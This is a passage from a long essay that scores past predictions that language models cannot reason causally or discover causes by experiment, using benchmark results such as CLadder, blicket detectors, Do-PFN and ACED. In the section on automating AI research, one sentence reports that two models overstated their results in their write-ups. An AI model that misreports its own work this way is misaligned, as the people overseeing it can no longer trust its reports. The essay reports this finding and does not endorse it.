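The object's mass cancels out. If the coefficient of friction μ is 0.4, the object stays in place on the table at accelerations up to about 4 meters per second squared. If the table accelerates faster than that, it slides out from under the object, as in the tablecloth trick. Both the rule and this exception can be learned from text.

LeCun was right that people seldom write down what everyone knows, but a model can learn such things from text that only implies them. For example, a story in which someone wheels a trolley of drinks to a guest, who takes a glass from it, makes sense only if the glasses moved with the trolley. A model that has learned this will predict the next words of such stories better than one that hasn't.

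OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by 2023 users were posting its correct answers to the table question. The first versions are unlikely to have picked up the answer from LeCun's interview, because their pre-training text ended in 2021, before he gave it. Those versions also took no images, so they had learned about tables from text and from people's feedback on their answers.

The example is useless for testing newer models because transcripts of the interview are online, as are Marcus and Davis's juice prompts. LeCun moved on to harder examples. In March 2023, he proposed a ring of seven gears, each meshing with its two neighbors, and asked which way gear 7 turns if gear 3 turns clockwise. Neighboring gears must turn in opposite directions, which is impossible in a ring with an odd number of gears, so none can move. GPT-4 got this wrong at first but got it right with a more careful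 prompt.

LeCun's prediction about the table failed within about a year. His broader view, that text contains too little information for human-level intelligence, doesn't depend on that example and needs separate evidence.

### The falling apple

*The False Promise of ChatGPT* (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023), an essay co-written by the linguist Noam Chomsky for The New York Times, made the most explicitly causal of the three claims. It argued that machine learning can describe and predict, but "does not posit any causal mechanisms or physical laws". In the essay's example of a dropped apple, "The apple falls" is a description, and "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds that the apple would not have fallen but for the force of gravity. The essay called the inability to say what could and could not be the case the "deepest flaw" of programs like ChatGPT.

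These three sentences nearly match the ladder of causation. The description reports an observation, the "prediction" concerns the effect of an intervention (opening one's hand), and the explanation contains a counterfactual. Chomsky and colleagues therefore allowed machines one more rung than Pearl had in 2018, perhaps without intending to.

They don't report asking ChatGPT about the apple. The only conversation they print is about whether it would be moral to make Mars habitable for humans. ChatGPT refuses to take a side, which they compare to the "banality of evil". But it also says that changing a planet's atmosphere might harm any organisms living there. This is a statement about what an action nobody has taken could cause, which the essay says such programs can't make.

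ChatGPT may have been repeating text from its training data, and it could repeat the explanation of the apple just as easily, since gravity is one of the most common explanations in print. A helium balloon is a better test, because a program that had only memorized the apple story would predict that the balloon falls. The balloon rises when released, and gravity is the cause there too, because it pulls harder on the surrounding air than on the balloon.

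Questions that a model can't answer by reciting familiar facts provide better evidence. Recent models answered most of the counterfactual questions in *METER* and CLadder correctly, which contradicts the view that such systems can't answer questions about what would have happened otherwise.

The essay makes two other predictions about language. One is that a program may take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John won't talk to anyone, when it means that there is no point in talking to him. Soon after the essay appeared, readers tried the sentence on ChatGPT and posted answers that interpreted it correctly. The other prediction is that languages no human could learn are as easy for these programs to learn as real ones. In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on English and on artificial languages made by scrambling English or adding rules that depend on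 counting words. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the artificial languages.

Chomsky and colleagues have a point that a system can predict successfully without explaining anything. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Models Are Not Ready to Make Scientific Discoveries* covers a Harvard and MIT study of one such case, networks trained on planetary orbits. Chomsky and colleagues were also right that children learn a language from far fewer words than a language model needs. But they used these points to support a claim about what the programs could not do, and that claim failed. It is not settled whether the programs have what Chomsky and colleagues call "true intelligence", since the definition depends partly on how the human mind works.

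### Beyond the published examples

SimpleBench, a test by the creator of the YouTube channel AI Explained, uses written questions about everyday situations that include distracting details. In one sample question, someone drops ice cubes into a pan while an egg fries. The question gives figures for each minute and asks how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute. The answer is zero because the ice melts, so no calculation is needed. Each question has six options, so random guessing would score about 17%.

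| System | SimpleBench score |
|---|---|
| People without special training | 84% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 18% |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 76% |

The first two models offer some evidence against the reply that newer systems do better only because they also train on pictures. GPT-4o trained on images and sound as well as text, but did no better than chance. R1 handles only text, but has learned to reason before it answers, and it scored 13 points higher. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that reasoning helped more than training on images in this period.

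Models did much worse in 2025 when they had to judge physical events in video. Florian Bordes and colleagues at Meta released IntPhys 2, a test that uses pairs of computer-generated scenes, one possible and one impossible. In an impossible scene, an object might vanish behind a screen or pass through a wall. Such scenes violate the expectations about objects that Lake and colleagues credited to infants. People nearly always identified the impossible scene, while most models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

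Saman Motamed and colleagues tested a different skill, generating video. They filmed 66 physical events, such as objects colliding or liquids pouring, and had video models continue each clip. They filmed every event twice and defined a perfect score as the similarity between the two recordings. The best model scored below 30%. OpenAI's Sora made some of the most realistic-looking clips but had one of the lowest physics scores.

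These results describe systems from early and mid-2025, more than a year ago, which is a long time for video models. They do show that a model's ability to describe physics in words didn't automatically carry over to visual input. For example, a model that could explain why a ball can't pass through a wall might fail to detect the error in a video of a ball doing so.

Robots are an even harder test, because a system can know that a cup will tip over without being able to hold it level. In 2023, a Google DeepMind team took a model trained on text and pictures from the web and trained it further on recordings of a robot arm, so that it could output movements as well as words. The resulting model, RT-2, succeeded at 62% of tasks with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, compared with 32% for an earlier system that lacked the web training. When the researchers asked it for something to use as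 a hammer, it chose a rock. This is fairly close to what A wanted from the octopus, though RT-2, unlike the octopus, could see the rock.

Physical Intelligence went further in April 2025 with π0.5, a model that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Only 2.4% of the examples in its first stage of training came from mobile robots doing housework. The rest included pictures and text from the web and recordings of other kinds of robots. Nothing suggests that the model could have controlled the robot's arms without any recordings of movement, but both RT-2 and π0.5 learned faster or more broadly because of what they had learned from the web.

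### LeCun's bet on world models

LeCun still sees language models as essentially a dead end. In November 2025, he told Mark Zuckerberg that he was leaving Meta, and he has since raised a reported $1 billion for a new firm, AMI, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. AMI builds world models instead of bigger chatbots. LeCun explained in an April account from Brown University (2026) that a system able to predict the state of the world after an action can use those predictions to plan. Gamble's *AI for the Real World* lists AMI's intended uses as industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare.

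This is a necessity claim, since LeCun thinks an intelligent machine must be able to predict the results of interventions. But he rejects the design claim. In the 2022 interview, he said critics think human designers have to supply such models, when "obviously we learn them". He disagrees more with Pearl on that question than with the people who build language models.

Yann LeCun supports this claim by comparing children with language models. "A four-year-old child has seen as much data as the biggest LLM", he says in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, and he adds that blind children get theirs through touch. In talks, he estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes per second, for a total of about 10¹⁴ bytes. He estimates that a large language model trains on about the same amount, roughly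 30 trillion pieces of words at 3 bytes each.

The number of bytes is a poor measure of what there is to learn, because each moment of vision is nearly identical to the last. Byte counts also don't explain why models trained on video aren't as clever as children. V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's group at Meta released in June 2025, trained on more than a million hours of Internet video, over sixty times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake.

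V-JEPA 2 is still the best illustration of what LeCun wants. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes its description and gives some background from his talks. In the 2022 interview, LeCun raised the problem that a language model can give a probability to every word in a list of 100,000, but nobody can list all the ways a video might continue. V-JEPA 2 addresses this by turning the video into a more abstract summary and learning to predict the summary of the parts it can't see, rather than their pixels. It can therefore ignore details such as the movement of each leaf.

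To control a robot arm, the researchers added a second stage of training on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, from which the model learned how each movement changes the scene. The robot then works in a loop:

1. It receives a picture of the goal, such as a cup in a new place.
2. The model predicts the summary of the scene that would follow from each of many possible sequences of movements.
3. The robot picks the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal.
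4. It makes the first movement, looks again, and repeats the process.

In terms of the ladder of causation, the first stage learned associations from passive video, and the second learned the effects of do(movement). Meta reported that the arm picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts, in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. The system did this without hand-coded physics, which supports LeCun's belief that machines can learn causal models mostly by watching, as long as they also get some experience of acting.

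Moving a cup is much weaker evidence that language models are a dead end. It is a modest achievement next to tidying an unfamiliar kitchen, which π0.5 did, and π0.5 grew out of a model trained on text and pictures. LeCun may well be right that we will never reach human-level intelligence "by just training on text", as he told IBM, but this is becoming hard to test because the leading companies no longer train on text alone. A fairer test of his position would train AMI's models and models descended from chatbots on the same robot recordings, then compare how well each handles objects and rooms that neither has seen.

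## The claim that language models cannot discover causes by experiment

V-JEPA 2 learned from recordings that people had chosen how a robot arm's movements change a scene. A scientist studying something new has to decide for herself what to change, then infer causes from the results. Some critics accept that language models can reason about known causes but doubt that they can discover unknown ones through such experiments.

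Pearl proposed a test in his interview with The Peterman Post. He would give a machine raw data on patients, smoking and cancer, let it run some experiments, and ask what it had learned. He doesn't think a language model could do this without access to articles on the Internet.

This version of the prediction is the hardest to dismiss, because a cause that nobody has found has not been described in any text. Pearl's test can't be run literally on a language model, since a model that had read no text wouldn't understand the instructions. A practical version asks the model about a system where what it has read doesn't help. Developmental psychologists were already giving children tests of this kind more than twenty years ago.

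### Rulers and teapots

*Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) makes the most detailed case that language models only pass on what people know. It compares the models to writing, print and libraries. Children also learn by imitation, but they check their ideas against the world and revise them. Nothing in a language model's training is designed to make it do that.

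Their first experiment was about tools. In one problem, someone needs to draw a circle without a compass and can use a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. People associate the ruler with a compass, but only the teapot would work. The researchers asked which object goes best with the usual tool in some questions and which would do the job in others.

| | Goes with the usual tool | Would do the job |
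|---|---|---|
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73% | 59% |
| Claude (2023) | 70% | 58% |
| text-davinci-003 | 60% | 9% |

Three of the four models were clearly worse than children at finding a new use for an object. GPT-4 was nine points behind the children, a gap that could be due to chance given the margins of error. It scored 67 points higher than text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier. Yiu and colleagues couldn't tell whether GPT-4's lead came from training on pictures or from human feedback.

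### The blicket detector

The second experiment used a blicket detector, a box that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain objects, called blickets, on it. Under an OR rule, any blicket turns the box on. Under an AND rule, all the blickets must be on the box together. The box and the word are invented, so general knowledge doesn't help.

Suppose A and C are the blickets among four objects. Under the OR rule, putting A alone on the box is enough to identify it as a blicket. Under the AND rule, no single object lights the box, so someone who tested only single objects would conclude that there were no blickets. If someone tests A and C together first and the box lights up, either or both could be responsible.

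Yiu and colleagues report that even four-year-olds who were left to play with the box worked out which objects were blickets and used them to turn it on. The children explored thoroughly under both rules, performing an average of 12.4 actions with an OR box and 12.5 with an AND box, according to *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022). The researchers then described the children's tests and results in words to several language models, including ChatGPT, and the models failed to infer the right rule. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) reports similar failures by Google's LaMDA and suggests that this kind of learning may need "self-initiated exploration", not just language.

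These experiments can't show whether the models are able to explore, because the models only read about tests that someone else had chosen. Adults also find it harder to learn from tests they didn't run themselves. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), some adults experimented with an AND machine while others watched a recording of those experiments. The experimenters correctly identified the objects 69% of the time, and the observers 45%.

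In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (2025), GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues let language models do the experiments themselves. A model had up to 32 steps, and in each it could put one object on the machine or take one off. The models did worse under the AND rule, although a program that always chose the most informative action solved both kinds of machine every time. Some models ruled out wrong answers more slowly than a program that acted at random. Most also made mistakes when given the perfect program's results, so they were poor at both choosing tests and interpreting the results.

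When four-year-olds see evidence that a machine follows an AND rule, they apply that rule to new objects whose results are ambiguous. Adults tend to fall back on OR. Most of the models did too, and they may have learned this tendency from adults' writing. Their similarity to adults supports the view that language models are imitators.

However, GX-Chen and colleagues reduced the bias by having the models list several hypotheses, treat them as equally likely, and choose actions that would rule out as many as possible. This method added no causal knowledge about the machine, so the models must already have been able to represent the AND rule.

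Samiei and colleagues, who include Gopnik, then compared newer models with adults on a machine with four objects. They called the active objects "nexioms" because people and models might have already encountered "blickets". Some models in the earlier work had cited the group's own papers as the source of their answers. The table shows how often the adults and each model correctly identified both the active objects and the rule.

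| | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

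GPT-5 did better than the adults under both rules. Samiei and colleagues write that even strong models generally remain below "top human performance" on AND machines, but they define the top humans as the participants who made no mistakes, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy.

The number of tests is a more useful comparison. There are 32 possible combinations of objects and rule, and a test with two possible results can at best halve the list, so an ideal experimenter needs about five tests. In its successful runs on AND machines, GPT-5 used 10.4 tests on average. Successful adults used 11.2, and the six top performers used 8.5. The best people are still more efficient, but GPT-5 does find a causal structure it couldn't have read about.

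The test uses only four objects and a light that never malfunctions. The researchers also told everyone the two possible rules before asking which one applied.

### Learning to experiment from a textbook

Lampinen and colleagues explain how a model trained mostly on text can learn to run experiments. Their own network learned to experiment on five variables by imitating an expert. Records of other people's experiments can teach a model both how to test a system and how to use the results. The model then learns the facts about a new system by running its own tests.

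This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the network has data from interventions by the time it has to act on a new system. Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that their network needed to intervene at that point, not just watch.

Another experiment used a system of ten variables, with a cue showing which five mattered. The network learned to test only those five, once each, even for sets of five it had never seen in training.

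Their last experiment used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict text. It chose among objects that differed in color, shape and texture, and earned a reward for picking the one that was unique in the property that mattered. To find out which property that was, the model could change an object, for example by making it the only red one, then pick it up and see whether it earned the reward. The prompt contained four worked examples, but the property that mattered in the new problem had not mattered in any of them. Chinchilla usually found it anyway, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

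The task had just three possible answers, and the researchers had searched for examples that worked well in the prompt. Still, Chinchilla is a cleaner test than GPT-5 of what text alone can teach, because GPT-5 also trained by trial and error. Yiu and colleagues concluded that machines "may need more than large-scale language and images" to match children. GPT-5's success doesn't refute that conclusion, since its training included more than language and images. There is modest evidence from Chinchilla's success that text alone teaches part of the skill.

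### Practice on simulated systems

Pearl's test also involves raw data, and engineers have built networks specifically to estimate causal effects from tables of numbers. Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, trained one as follows:

1. A program invents a structural causal model at random.
2. It generates a table of observational data from that model.
3. It intervenes on the same model and records the outcomes.
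4. The network sees the table, predicts the outcomes of the interventions, and adjusts its weights to reduce the error.

After training on millions of invented systems, the network can take a new table of data and estimate what an intervention would do, without a causal graph or further training. It has 7.3 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and was trained for 48 hours on one graphics card. On simulated test data, it did about as well as methods that were given the correct graph.

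The program that generates the practice systems contains assumptions about which causal structures are common, and the network learns those assumptions. The method is therefore consistent with the theorem that observational data alone don't determine causal effects.

The two hospitals with identical totals show what happens when the data can't decide. Suppose that 60% of the practice systems that produce those totals work like the first hospital, where the drug helps, and 40% work like the second, where it harms. The best the network can do is to average them:

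- everyone gets the drug: 0.6 × 65% + 0.4 × 50% = 59% recover
- no one gets the drug: 0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 70% = 61% recover

The network would predict that the drug lowers recovery by two points, when the drug raises it by ten points at one hospital and lowers it by twenty at the other. If the network had been trained on a different mix of practice systems, it would give a different answer for the same table. Robertson and colleagues prove that their training aims at the best possible predictions on average over the practice systems, but they acknowledge that this doesn't mean the network can estimate every causal effect.

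In 2025, Vahid Balazadeh and colleagues released a similar network, CausalPFN. They state that its main assumption is "strong ignorability", which means that the table includes every confounder and that every kind of patient has some chance of getting either treatment. The first hospital's records meet that condition with the severity column but not without it.

*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2026) compared several networks of this type on simulated systems with known effects, varying which columns each method could see. No network was best in every case, and some networks' estimates changed when the true effect had not. A two-part method did about as well as these networks and better than several of them. It used a standard causal formula suited to the available columns, and an ordinary prediction network to estimate the numbers in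 the formula.

That is very close to the inference engine Pearl proposed in 2018, in which people supply the assumptions that determine the formula and deep learning fills in the numbers. His design is still among the best for this job, though others also work.

### Orbits without gravity

A network can also predict observations well without finding the law behind them. The Harvard and MIT study of planetary orbits, which Keyon Vafa and colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known example. They trained a network on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' next positions very accurately. They then gave it a little extra training to output the force on a planet, and searched for a formula that matched its answers. If the network had learned Newton's law, they should have found

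F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The formulas they found instead made no physical sense, and they changed depending on which solar systems the researchers used.

People were in a similar position for decades after Kepler described the planets' orbits, until Newton explained them. The study is good evidence that a network trained only to predict won't necessarily discover a simple law, even when one exists. It is much weaker evidence about an agent that can run experiments and write down an equation to test, because this network could do neither.

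### Fifteen experiments to save a greenhouse

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest thing so far to a practical version of Pearl's test. In the main part, ACED-Repair, the output of a simulated system, such as a greenhouse, data center or hospital ward, has dropped. An agent has 15 experiments to find out why and recommend a repair. It can adjust about 25 controls and read 26 measurements, all with realistic names. But the researchers assigned the names to causal roles at random, so knowledge from articles is an unreliable guide.

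In one greenhouse, the irrigation system runs about 12 times a day when the best setting is 25.6. This causes a hidden nutrient problem that damages the leaves. Three treatments reduce the damage without removing its cause, and three other controls lower the yield at high doses. Canopy temperature and soil moisture correlate with yield only because both depend on when the crop was planted, which the agent can't see. Correcting the irrigation raises the yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square meter per week.

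In each experiment, the agent either records 400 units of the system as they are or sets any combination of controls on 400 new ones. It can also write code to analyze the results. A repair passes if it achieves at least 90% of the improvement from the best repair known to the graders. If correcting the irrigation is the best repair here, the agent has to recover at least 315 of the missing 350 grams. To solve the system, the agent must also explain the cause well enough, by naming the measurement that reveals it, the misleading correlations, and the direction of each important control's effect.

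GPT-6 Astra solved 43% of the systems by this stricter standard, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 32%, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models each solved less than 4%. Astra passed 53% when only repairs were counted.

The scores vary greatly across the nine hidden structures. The table shows the percentage of systems each model repaired, whether or not it explained the cause.

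| Hidden structure | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only one setting can reach the hidden cause | 83% | 65% |
| One control improves the reported outcome but not the real one | 78% | 72% |
| The treatment works only within a range of doses | 72% | 37% |
| A confounder makes a harmless variable look like the cause | 61% | 53% |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 61% | 3% |
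| The available records are a biased selection | 56% | 58% |
| The correlation points in the wrong direction | 56% | 38% |
| Two independent causes each do part of the damage | 6% | 2% |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another, and there is a second cause | 6% | 0% |

(Astra's figures come from only 18 attempts per structure, so 6% is a single success. Opus attempted 60 systems of each kind.)

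Astra used experiments to repair more than half of the systems in which the correlation was backwards, so these models are not just following correlations. Critics who say that language models can't discover unfamiliar causes have to explain those repairs.

The prediction holds only in the last two rows. Suppose two faults each reduce the greenhouse's output by 175 grams. Repairing one produces a large and obvious improvement but recovers only half the loss. An agent that stops there fails, and most did. No model repaired more than 6% of the systems in either row. In three attempts, Opus identified exactly which subgroup should get the treatment, but each time it left out the repair for the second cause.

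Chen and colleagues also traced how far each investigation got. In its first run, Astra tested a relevant control in isolation in 94% of systems and moved it in the helpful direction in 89%. But in half of the systems it never tried a combination of settings that would have passed, usually because it lacked a second control or the right dose. Opus had trouble earlier, testing a relevant control in isolation in only 59% of systems. The agents were much better at recognizing a working repair than at finding one, since they almost always recommended one if they had tried it.

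### A short script does almost as well

Astra's 53% looks less impressive next to a simple program that repaired 51% of the same systems. The program records the system once, ranks the controls by how strongly they correlate with the outcome, and tests the top three in both directions. It then adjusts the dose of the best one or two. Even in systems that Chen and colleagues designed to make correlations misleading, correlation was a good guide to which controls to test first.

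The comparison is somewhat unfair to Astra, because the program kept all its data. The agents could see only their latest result and their own notes, although they could use code to reanalyze earlier data. When the researchers let Astra see its full history, it repaired 65% of the systems instead of 50% in its first run, and solved 56% instead of 41%. That puts it well ahead of the program. Full memory also helped Opus repair more systems, but it made no clear difference for Sol. Some of Astra's trouble was therefore with keeping track of evidence and not with causal reasoning. (Single runs are noisy, though. Sol solved 43%, 22% and 31% of the same systems in three runs under the same conditions.)

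The program can't explain what went wrong, and it repaired none of the systems in the last two rows. A more sophisticated program, which first inferred a causal graph from data, did slightly worse and also failed on those two structures. The hardest systems were therefore also hard for these two hand-built causal methods.

Chen and colleagues didn't test people, so we can't tell whether 43% is a poor score. An engineer given 15 experiments, 25 controls and misleading names might do better or worse. The names also remove an advantage that scientists normally have, since a real agronomist would suspect the irrigation early.

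The second part, ACED-Query, gives the agent the effect or decision to investigate. The best agent, based on Opus, got 94% of the main questions right. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90%, though it almost never repaired a system in the first part. This suggests that deciding what to investigate is the main obstacle, but the two parts must also differ in other ways, because Astra, the best at repairs, got between 41% and 77% on these questions, depending on the software around it. One likely factor is that agents had only four turns to answer.

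CauSciBench, a 2026 test by Sawal Acharya and colleagues, covers causal inference in real scientific research. Chen and colleagues point out that such tests usually give the model the evidence, so they measure its ability to analyze better than its ability to experiment.

### Research with no list of controls

In ACED, the agent is given a list of everything it can change, whereas researchers usually have to think of that themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) describes a test of whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method, so their results are weak evidence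 that models can discover one.

This is the most direct evidence for the critics, because each training run is an experiment and the models could choose which runs to do. But it comes from a single problem, which some people had already solved. Most human researchers would probably not have found the method either.

Machines have made discoveries in the laboratory, though with more help from people. In 2009, Ross King and colleagues reported that a robot called Adam had proposed and tested ideas about which yeast genes produce certain enzymes, and that some of its new findings were right. Adam used logic and a model of yeast metabolism written by people, so its success supports Pearl's approach more than deep learning. Robin, a 2025 system from the research organization FutureHouse, is a better example because it uses language models. It suggested the glaucoma drug ripasudil for dry macular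 degeneration, an eye disease, and the drug had the desired effect on cells in the laboratory. Robin chose the experiments, people carried them out, and Robin analyzed the results.

Robin had read the scientific literature first, so it wouldn't satisfy Pearl's condition, but no human biologist would either. The result also concerns only cells in a dish and doesn't show whether the drug helps patients.

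### Scoring the claim

The performance claim failed in its general form. GPT-5 did this better than adults, more often identifying causes that it couldn't have read about, and GPT-6 Astra repaired about half of a set of systems where its reading was no help. Astra also learned the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. Yiu and colleagues qualified their claim with "(Yet)" in the title, and their statement that language models "are not innovators themselves" was a fair description of the models of 2023.

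The claim held in a narrower form. The models that Chen and colleagues tested were unreliable at experimenting, especially when a problem had more than one cause, and without full memory the best model was hardly better than a short program at finding repairs. Companies have since released stronger models, including Claude Fable 5.2, so even the narrower claim may not last. Pearl's own version remains unsettled because nobody can test it literally, and ACED replaces his patients with simulated systems.

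The data claim held, because every system that found a new causal effect either intervened or relied on outside assumptions, such as those built into the simulator that generated Do-PFN's training data.

The design claim failed as a requirement, since GPT-5 and Astra have no built-in causal module, but as advice it has more support here than anywhere else in the debate. Fixed causal formulas compete well with networks trained to do without them, and on ACED-Query a hand-built experimenter scored 96%, slightly above the best language model. An engineer who needs a causal estimate today and knows which variables matter has good reason to use Pearl's methods. A language model can also use these methods as a tool by running them as code.

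## How the predictions compare, and what they teach

The table lists the seven claims by date, with the evidence that did most to decide each one.

| Date | Claim | Test | Reading and verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Lake and colleagues: machines need causal models to learn as people do | Unfamiliar video games | Performance: held for networks trained from scratch on each task. Necessity: not settled |
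| 2018 | Pearl: learning from data stops at correlation | The firing squad and similar stories | Data: held. Performance: held in a narrower form. Design: failed for answering causal questions. Necessity: not settled |
| 2018–2021 | Pearl, Schölkopf, Bengio and others: models without causal structure fail when conditions change | Pictures from new places, unfamiliar games | Performance: held for networks trained on narrow data. Design: failed as a requirement. Necessity: proved for idealized agents |
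| 2020–2023 | Bender and Koller, LeCun, Chomsky and colleagues: text can't teach how the world works | Sums, pushed tables, "what if" questions | Performance: failed. Data: held in a narrower form. Necessity: not settled |
| 2022 | Marcus: deep learning is hitting a wall | NetHack, freelance projects, mathematics | Performance: failed. Design: failed, though tools help |
| 2023 | *Causal Parrots*: language models only repeat causal statements | Causal questions with nonsense names | Performance: failed |
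| 2023 | Yiu and colleagues: language models can't discover new causes | Blicket detectors, simulated greenhouses | Data: held. Performance: held in a narrower form. Design: failed as a requirement |

All seven predictions included a performance claim, and it failed every time as a statement about neural networks or language models in general. The design claim failed in all four predictions that made it, although using Pearl's methods is still good advice for anyone estimating a causal effect. The data claim had the best record. The necessity claim mostly remains open because its defenders rarely say what would refute it.

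The data claim's record is less impressive than it looks, because the claim stays close to a theorem. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, point out that turning a vague argument into a testable statement usually weakens it. The weaker statement is more likely to be true but rules out less. This applies to every "narrower form" in the table.

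The claims also differed in how long they held up. GPT-3 could do sums before Bender and Koller presented their paper saying a pure language model couldn't. LeCun's example of the object on the table lasted about a year. Marcus's NetHack example lasted four and a half years, and the complaint that networks need far more practice than people at a new game lasted about ten. A model can answer a question about an object on a table in one reply, but it needs hundreds or thousands of steps to win a game. Four examples are too few to establish a pattern, but claims about taking actions seem to have held up longer than claims about answering questions.

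### Where the forecasts went wrong

Pearl mistakenly applied a true theorem about networks that have only observational records to language models, which were trained on text about interventions. Others noticed this mismatch before he acknowledged it. *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes its writer as "gleefully surprised" to see Pearl adopt a view in 2023 that the writer already held.

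It is easy to read too much into an impossibility proof. Armstrong and colleagues discuss Bruce Edmonds, who used the "No Free Lunch" theorems to argue that no intelligence can outperform all others in every possible circumstance. We can infer almost nothing about the future of AI from this, because a program could still outperform every person in every situation that a person will ever meet.

Pearl had been on the wrong side of a similar argument early in his career. He told The Peterman Post that he worked on superconducting computer memory at RCA Laboratories while rivals worked on semiconductors. Semiconductor memory lost its contents when the power failed, and he recalls thinking, "It was obvious it will never work". Semiconductors won despite this flaw, because a computer can keep a permanent copy of its data somewhere else.

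*Causal Parrots* makes a different mistake by treating the training objective as a limit on what a network learns. Pre-training rewards a language model for predicting text, whatever method it uses, so the model isn't necessarily limited to repeating text. If a statistics textbook prints a problem and then its solution, one way to predict the solution is to solve the problem. Repeating facts can't explain how well reasoning models now do on CLadder questions with nonsense names.

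Ferenc Huszár, a machine learning researcher at the University of Cambridge who works on causality, wrote in a March 2023 blog post, *We May be Surprised Again*, that he had underrated first deep learning and then language models for similar reasons. He doubted deep learning because the theory he had learned couldn't explain why such large networks would work on new data. With language models, nothing in the mathematics of predicting text guarantees that a good predictor will also reason well, and he mistook the missing guarantee for a sign that it wouldn't.

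Many networks that predict the training text equally well behave differently on a question that isn't in it, and we can't tell from the training objective alone which of these networks we'll get. That depends on the network's design, the data and the training algorithm, and at present the only way to find out is to train a network and test it. Causality researchers may be especially prone to the error of predicting a network's behavior from its objective alone, since so much of their field consists of proving what a given kind of data can't determine.

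Bender and Koller concluded from GPT-2's five attempts at one prompt, three plus five, that the problem was beyond any model trained only to predict text. Five attempts are enough to show that GPT-2 was bad at this prompt, but no number of failures by one model can show that all models of its kind will fail. A single success by another such model is enough to refute that claim. Marcus and Davis did better by collecting 157 tests, but they too drew conclusions about the whole method from two versions of GPT-3.

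The last recurring error is restating a failed claim without offering a new way to test it. In his later scorecards, Marcus defended his point about "pure scaling", which may be right, instead of the claim in his 2022 title that deep learning was hitting a wall. Changing a claim can be useful, as when Pearl revised his account in 2023 and added a forecast about the smallpox vaccine story that anyone could check. The forecast made his revision more useful than a defense of the old wording would have been.

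### Mistakes by the people keeping score

The most common error in scoring these predictions is to treat a high benchmark score as proof of causal reasoning. On CLadder, a random forest that saw only superficial features beat GPT-5.5 run without reasoning, so a model can score high on that benchmark without reasoning causally.

A related error is to assume that success at one task carries over to similar tasks. GPT-6 Astra mastered unfamiliar puzzle games but solved fewer than half of the simulated systems in *ACED*, so its success at the games doesn't show that it can find unknown causes in general.

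Hindsight also distorts the scoring. Armstrong and colleagues recommend judging a prediction by what people knew when it appeared and ignoring its author's later comments about it. By that standard, *Causal Parrots* was a reasonable conjecture because it fit the test results of 2023. A reasonable forecast can still be wrong, and someone who forgets this will learn only that the people who made wrong forecasts were foolish.

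People also shouldn't grade their own predictions. Armstrong and colleagues had nine volunteers assess what the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 for 2009. They split his book into 172 statements, randomized the order for the volunteers, and allowed two extra years for a prediction to come true. Of 531 assessments, 27% were "true" and 15% "weakly true". Armstrong and colleagues considered this total of 42% impressive, given how specific many of the statements were. In assessments Kurzweil commissioned himself, the figure was 94% (102 of 108) or 86% (127 of 147).

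Marcus's scorecards, in which he marked most of his essay "still true", have the same weakness, as do the reports of companies that choose which benchmarks to publish. An easy fix would be to have several people with no stake in the result judge the original wording against the evidence.

### Perceptrons

The closest precedent for the causal argument is Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969), which analyzed the perceptron, a simple kind of neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had developed in the late 1950s. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold.

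A perceptron that looks at each switch separately can't learn the rule for a staircase lamp, which is on when exactly one of two switches is up. Let a and b be the weights for the two switches, and θ the threshold. To get every case right, the machine needs:

- neither switch up, lamp off: 0 ≤ θ
- only the bottom switch up, lamp on: a > θ
- only the top switch up, lamp on: b > θ
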